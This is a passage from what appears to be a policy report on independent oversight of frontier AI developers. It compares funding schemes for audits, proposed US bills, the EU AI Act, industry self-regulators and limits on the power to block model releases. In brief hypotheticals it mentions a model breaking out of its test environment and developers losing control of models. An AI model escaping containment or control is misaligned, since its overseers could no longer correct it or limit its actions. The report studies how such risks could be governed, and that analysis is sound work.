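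The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni's job involved working with other companies to ensure that AI systems could still be monitored, and confidential information had been removed from any documents Balesni shared. The researchers also feared that OpenAI's communication about the firings had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

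The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A developer may reasonably forbid employees to share some information, such as details that would help someone steal a model, even with an evaluator it has invited. Korbak's job could have included talking to METR without allowing him to pass on everything he knew. But a broad rule about sensitive information could cover almost anything an evaluator would find useful, and OpenAI has not said what information was involved. The three researchers have an interest in defending their reputations, and OpenAI has an interest in defending its decision.

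The dismissals could weaken outside evaluation even if OpenAI was right to dismiss the employees. Others who are unsure what they may tell METR now have a strong reason to say nothing. Financial auditors would likewise learn little if a client's accountants feared dismissal for answering their questions. OpenAI could reduce its employees' reluctance by publishing clear rules on what they may tell evaluators and letting someone outside management decide disputed cases.

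### Other ways to pay

Good audits are cheap enough to be paid for in another way. If a level 3 audit cost $5 million a year, auditing all six signatories would cost $30 million a year. That is about twice CAISI's annual budget but a trivial sum for companies of this size.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, with the Frontier Model Forum bringing the first contributors together. This resembles Gujarat's central pool, and it would stop a single company from punishing an auditor by withholding payment. But in Gujarat the researchers raised the money and assigned the auditors, so the plants controlled neither. If the Forum ran the fund, its members could still jointly drop an auditor they all found too strict.

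Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention. An insurer that would have to pay for an accident wants to know how likely the accident is, so it has little use for a flattering report. But its interest is limited to the losses it covers, which might be only a small part of the losses from a catastrophe. The plan does not recommend a particular model because there is so little evidence on how the alternatives work.

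Random assignment of auditors would be the hardest part of the Gujarat reform to copy in a voluntary scheme. The regulator in Gujarat required plants to accept the auditors they were assigned. An AI company in a voluntary scheme could accept its assigned auditor in the first year, receive a harsh report, and leave the scheme before the second year.

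## What legal powers would independent oversight need?

A company can leave a voluntary scheme after one harsh report, so an overseer that publishes such reports needs legal backing. In 2026 members of Congress proposed several laws that would provide it. The mildest would only require developers to show their models to the government before release, and the strongest would let the government shut a model down. Congress had passed none by early December. The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August.

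### What an overseer must be able to do

Suppose a model breaks out of its test environment while the developer is still testing it, and some employees think the company plans to release it with weak safeguards. An overseer would need seven things to handle this well:

1. The power to set standards. Otherwise the developer can raise its own danger threshold until the model passes.
2. The power to demand access to models and documents. If the company chooses what to show, the overseer may never hear about the escape.
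3. The power to delay or block a release. An overseer that can only give advice may prove that the model is dangerous and then watch the company release it.
4. The power to punish breaches. If a delay would cost $200 million and the largest fine is $1 million, a company that cares only about money will pay the fine.
5. A duty to publish its findings. When results stay secret, nobody outside can tell a strict overseer from a lenient one, and officials can bury a result that embarrasses a friend.
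6. Protection for whistleblowers. The overseer can demand a document only if it suspects that the document exists, and employees who fear dismissal will not tell it what to ask for.
7. Stable funding. An overseer with too few experts has to accept the company's explanation of what happened. The Institute for Progress's estimate of what CAISI needs, $84 million a year, would come to $14 million for each of the September accord's six signatories.

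No single body needs to hold all these powers. An agency could run the tests, a court could decide whether to block a release, and state attorneys general could sue over breaches. A company or a president would then have to influence several institutions to get their way. The drawback is that each institution may wait for another to act.

### Seven designs compared

Four of the designs in the table are laws or proposed laws: a bill from Senator Mark Warner, an unpublished Senate draft, the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives, and the EU's AI Act. The others rely on private regulators. A self-regulatory organisation, such as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), is an industry body that makes binding rules with the approval and supervision of a government agency. In a regulatory market, companies must buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses.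 Dean Ball's private governance plan would protect companies from some lawsuits if they choose to get a certificate from a licensed private body.

| Design | Who sets the standard | Access to models | Power to stop a release | Punishment | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warner's bill | A safety board in the Commerce Department | At least 45 days before release | None reported | Standards would be enforceable | Unclear |
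| Senate draft | Congress, through a general duty of care | The commerce secretary could demand proof and send auditors | Yes, but companies could go to court | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| FRONTIER Act | The company, subject to minimum requirements from the Commerce Department | Licensed private verifiers, at any time, for the largest developers | Yes, for 45 or 90 days at a time | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | Redacted audit reports |
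| EU AI Act | EU legislators, with details in the European code | The Commission can demand documents and test models | Yes, but companies need no approval before release | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No general duty to publish test results |
| FINRA-style body | The industry body, with a government agency's approval | A condition of membership | Through suspension or expulsion | Fines, suspension or expulsion | Disciplinary decisions |
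| Regulatory market | The government sets the goals and private regulators write the rules | Whatever the private regulator demands | Only if the law gives private regulators this power | Loss of the regulator's approval | Depends on the licence |
| Ball's private governance | Licensed private bodies | A condition of certification | No | Loss of protection from lawsuits | Depends on the licence |

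Legislators could add whistleblower protection to any of these designs, but they sometimes leave it out. A June discussion draft in the House included it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, does not include it in any of its nine sections. The EU's whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act, and California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff. The private designs have a funding advantage because their regulators charge the companies fees and do not depend on a yearly vote in Congress. But a regulator that depends on fees from a few companies has a reason to please them.

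### Warner's bill

Warner, a Virginia Democrat, began with a weaker bill. Under the version he introduced in July, developers would have had to give the NSA a model's weights at least 21 days before release, or pay at least $100,000 for every day the model stayed available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the minimum penalty is about 0.07 percent of a day's revenue. The NSA could not have required repairs. Its director would only have shared guidance to "inform voluntary vendor actions", according to *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding.

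According to the text published by Senator Warner's office (2026), the July bill covered any model that could perform well, perhaps after modification, at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, "national economic security" or public health or safety. A definition based on abilities covers dangerous models from even the smallest developers. But it could also impose the full duties on a start-up, and an official could stretch "national economic security" to cover a model that threatens a favoured industry.

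In September Warner replaced the July bill's approach with a stronger one in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes its main terms. An AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have to adopt safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

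On 29 September, the day of the White House accord, Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent. This procedure fails if any senator objects (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected.

Cruz said the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and he would prefer a role for "independent judges". This is his best argument. In June the same department had shut down two of Anthropic's models with a letter that no other agency reviewed. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could almost certainly dismiss the board's members. The companies might also influence the board, because it would need their help to write technical standards and would sit in a department that promotes their industry.

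Cruz also said that Congress must not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner". That was a fair criticism of Warner's procedure, which would have passed a bill without a recorded vote before it had a number. But Cruz was negotiating his own bill in private. Two weeks earlier, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that nobody had published the text of Cruz's bill. Cruz had also cancelled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

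His remaining reasons were that a federal law must deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and that America is in an economic and ideological race with China. The patchwork is a reason to add preemption to Warner's bill. The race with China would be a stronger objection if the bill imposed long delays, but 45 days is about two weeks longer than the review developers already accept voluntarily. The wait would be harder for a start-up, because 45 days could use up about an eighth of a year's funding.

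### The Senate draft

Cruz's own negotiations involved John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Citing Senate aides, Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that their draft would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. States could no longer enforce their own laws on some of the same risks, such as the use of AI to design biological weapons.

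Three days later, Rozen (2026) added in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test its products. It was unclear what would count as "reasonable".

SB 53 mostly requires a developer to follow its own safety framework. Under a duty of care, a judge could find a company at fault even if it had fully followed its framework, so a judge rather than the company would set the standard. But judges would probably look to what other developers do, much as they came to defer to employers' anti-discrimination policies. Companies could therefore weaken the duty without lobbying, by agreeing on modest safety practices.

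A vague duty also helps an official who wants leverage over companies. The secretary could send auditors to a company that had criticised the president but accept only a letter from one that had not. The draft poses less risk to small developers because it would cover only the most capable models.

The senators also disagreed about who should run the tests. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to do it. These laboratories have long experience with nuclear weapons, and most belong to the Energy Department. Using them would take some of the work away from the Commerce Department, whose main job is to help business.

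The talks had stalled by 29 September. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that the committee could not take up a bill until the "lame duck" session between the November election and the start of the new Congress.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, put forward in July. It grew out of a draft that he wrote with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Representative Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three levels of duty:

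| Developer | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
| Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years | Also follow a published safety framework, register with the government and undergo a yearly audit |
| Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over three years | Also hire a licensed private verifier to assess risks continuously |

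These thresholds protect start-ups well, but in a few years they may exempt some that should be regulated, because the bill lets the government raise the thresholds but not lower them. If someone learns to train a dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, the developer could escape every duty, and Congress would have to pass another law.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the bill, notes that three of the four kinds of incident that developers must report need not involve any harm. For example, a company would have 72 hours to report losing control of a model, even if nobody was harmed. The earlier draft allowed 15 days. A rule like this would give outsiders some of the data they now lack.

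Companies could most easily capture this arrangement through the test that the private verifiers would apply. The verifiers would judge whether, given a developer's precautions, a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer expects $100 billion of benefits from a model that has a 2 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected cost of the disaster is $20 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes. Few people would accept a one-in-fifty chance of such a disaster, especially if most of the benefits went to the company and its customers. The developer would also supply most of the evidence about the benefits.

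Each developer would hire its own verifier, which creates the same conflict of interest as any audit that the client pays for. The bill's main response is to have the Government Accountability Office report every year on whether verifiers remain independent of the industry. That would help Congress notice a problem but would not stop a developer from replacing a strict verifier. Politicians could also pressure verifiers, because a new under secretary appointed by the commerce secretary would decide which of them get a licence.

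The bill would prevent states from imposing new transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risks, and its targets include SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The June draft would have overridden state laws for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, state attorneys general could choose to receive developers' reports and enforce the federal rules. This is a valuable protection against political favouritism, because California could sue a developer that the president wanted to leave alone.

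### Prospects after the midterms

Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 expires, and its supporters must reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers from January, so Cruz will no longer chair the committee that must consider most of these proposals. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that two Democrats and a Republican are forming a House group on AI safety, and that 91 percent of Americans in a Quinnipiac poll wanted safety guardrails for AI.

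A bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate. Some Republicans disagree, including Josh Hawley of Missouri, who supports mandatory testing before release. But there is no sign yet of enough votes to override a veto.

The states' experience suggests that a weak law is more likely than a strong one. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of state and foreign rules, finds that the strictest state bills failed, while more modest bills that mirrored industry practice became law. Thomas Massie, a departing Republican congressman, also expects little from Congress. In a post quoted by Newsweek, he wrote that it will never "bite the hand that feeds it".

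### The coalition's demands

On 16 September, while the Senate talks were still under way, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Institute for Family Studies and Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act. They made three main demands in the letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published. The government, "not AI companies", should set binding safety standards. Independent audits should be mandatory, both before companies use a model internally and before they release it. Federal law should be a minimum that states may exceed.

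Warner's bill would largely meet the demand for government standards. The FRONTIER Act would meet it only partly, because it would set a minimum and let companies write their own frameworks above it. It also conflicts with the demand on state laws. The demand for checks before internal use is especially sensible after the Hugging Face break-in, which involved models that OpenAI had not released.

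The letter asks Congress to empower the government but does not say how to stop the White House from misusing that power. It also does not explicitly ask for a power to block releases, and it mentions whistleblower protection only as one of several other measures that deserve attention.

Several politicians prefer voluntary arrangements. House Speaker Mike Johnson praised the companies' "robust internal controls" and promised only that Congress would keep "steady hands at the wheel". When a reporter asked Trump why tech leaders should regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people." Thom Tillis, a Republican senator from North Carolina, made a better case for starting with the industry. He suggested that companies work out which rules they could operate under and then seek some kind of certification, perhaps modelled on the international standards for quality management.

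Tillis's approach would draw on companies' knowledge, and outside certifiers could at least check that companies follow their own procedures. But quality-management certificates mostly show that a company has a process, not that its products are safe. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, raised the larger problem when he asked whether companies approaching "the biggest IPOs in human history" would really regulate themselves if it hurt their share price.

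### What the European Commission can do

The EU has already settled most of the questions that divide the US Senate. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. If the documents are not enough or it suspects a systemic risk, it can demand access to the source code and test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw it. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a dangerous model, so an investigation doesn't have to start with a politician or a rival company.

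The fines are large enough to matter. For a company with $50 billion in worldwide turnover, a 3 percent fine would be $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, lower or raise a fine.

The Commission's powers have two important limits. Companies need no approval before release, so an unsafe model may reach the public before anyone in government has tested it, and withdrawing it is useless if people have already copied its weights. The act's duties also apply mainly to models that a company puts on the EU market, so the Commission's power over a model that exists only on a developer's own servers in California is less clear, even if the model breaks into European computers.

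The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which also negotiates trade agreements and wants Europe to have successful AI companies. Trade or industrial policy could therefore influence a safety decision. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. A commissioner might treat an American developer leniently to avoid tariffs on European cars, or threaten it with a fine to win a trade concession. Companies could also exploit the AI Office's need for technical advice.

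### Private regulators with government backing

FINRA polices more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Unlike a trade association, it has generally mandatory membership for firms that deal with the public, and a firm that loses its membership usually loses its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its punishments. Thomas proposes a similar industry body with legal powers for AI. Developers would pay for it, its staff could earn industry salaries, and government approval of its rules would reduce the antitrust problem that weakened Responsible Care.

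FINRA's history also shows how members can capture such a body. Its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, was supposed to supervise the dealers on the Nasdaq stock market, who then quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that for 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks, dealers almost never used odd eighths. As a result, the gap between the buying and selling price of those stocks hardly ever fell below 25 cents, and investors paid more. Two years later the SEC censured the association for failing to police its dealers, who had too much influence over it.

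Christie and Schultz could catch the dealers because price quotes were public. No comparable data exists for AI safety, so the capture of an AI body might go unnoticed for longer. The body would also have only a few large members, each paying a big share of its budget. Those members could write rules that suited their own methods and were expensive for newcomers. Congress could reduce these risks by giving outsiders most of the board seats and exempting small companies from the most expensive requirements.

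A president could not dismiss the staff of such a body, but could dismiss the officials who approve its rules. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI body would therefore probably need a government agency's approval before it shut a developer out of the market, and political influence could return at that point.

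A regulatory market replaces the single industry body with several private regulators. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describe it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government sets a target, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators compete to find the cheapest and most effective way to meet it, and every company must hire one. The government checks the results and revokes the licence of any regulator that misses the target. Competition could lower the cost for small developers and produce better methods than a government agency would invent.

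The plan works best where failures are common enough to count. Suppose a careful regulator's clients have a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a lenient regulator's clients have a 1 percent chance. Even the lenient regulator would have about a 90 percent chance of going ten years without a catastrophe. By then it may have attracted most of the companies, because its rules are cheaper to follow. The government could inspect the regulators' methods instead of waiting for disasters, but it would then need much of the expertise it hoped to leave to the market. A politician could also threaten to revoke a regulator's licence to put pressure on the companies that use it.

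Participation in Ball's system would be voluntary. A developer that met the standards of a licensed private body would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. For example, if a criminal used a certified model to attack a hospital, the hospital could not sue the developer for damages. If a private body ignored violations, the government could revoke its licence, and the developers it had certified would lose their protection.

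Protection from lawsuits is a clever way to encourage companies to join without forcing them. It is worth most to developers whose models are easiest to misuse, which are the ones an overseer most wants to reach. But those developers would also gain the most from a lenient certifier, and people harmed by a wrongly certified model would lose their right to sue. A small developer that stayed out would bear no direct cost, although it would face lawsuits that its certified rivals did not. A company confident of winning in court could also stay out, and nobody under Ball's system could stop it from releasing a dangerous model.

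### Who should be able to stop a release?

The power to block a release is the hardest to design. Without it, the public depends on the company's restraint, but an official who can block a model can also demand something in exchange for approving it.

Officials without a general power to block AI models can still misuse other powers to do so. The government had no such general authority in June 2026, but it used export controls to shut down Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In August, Senator Warner and four other Democratic senators complained in a letter that the government was treating Anthropic and OpenAI unpredictably (announced in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). A law could give officials a power to block models and make it harder to abuse than the powers they already use for this purpose.

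The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but a provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. The secretary would have to give reasons for each order and specify what the developer must do to have it lifted. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive a copy of every order.

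The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If it had been law in June, Anthropic could have argued that the export-control letter was unlawful. But an official could get around this clause by giving another reason, such as protecting military supplies or keeping technology from foreign spies. The clause would not have stopped the Pentagon from calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

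Time limits on suspension orders reduce the threat an official can make but don't remove it. If a suspension costs a company $5 million a day, a 45-day order costs it $225 million, even if a judge later finds the order baseless. A company might reasonably avoid the order by doing the official a favour that costs less.

Cruz's preference for judges could help here. American merger law already divides the work between agencies and judges. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. An agency that wants to stop the merger generally has to persuade a federal judge. Judges serve for life, and after *Slaughter* they are among the few federal decision-makers a president cannot dismiss.

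But judges know little about AI, and the company will often have better experts than the government. Judges can also defer too much to officials, as the D.C. Circuit arguably did when it accepted the Pentagon's view of Anthropic. And a dangerous model could do a lot of damage while lawyers prepare their arguments. One compromise would let the overseer stop a release for ten days on its own authority but require a judge's approval for anything longer. An unjustified order would then cost the company in the example at most $50 million, and the overseer could still act on the day it found the danger.

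None of these limits helps when an official refuses to block a friend's model, because there is no order to challenge. Under the FRONTIER Act, a private verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, but the secretary would only have to consider acting. Congress could require the secretary to answer each warning in writing within a few days and to send the warning and the answer to the state attorneys general who enforce the act. The secretary could still decline to block the model, but officials whom the president cannot dismiss would have a record of the decision.
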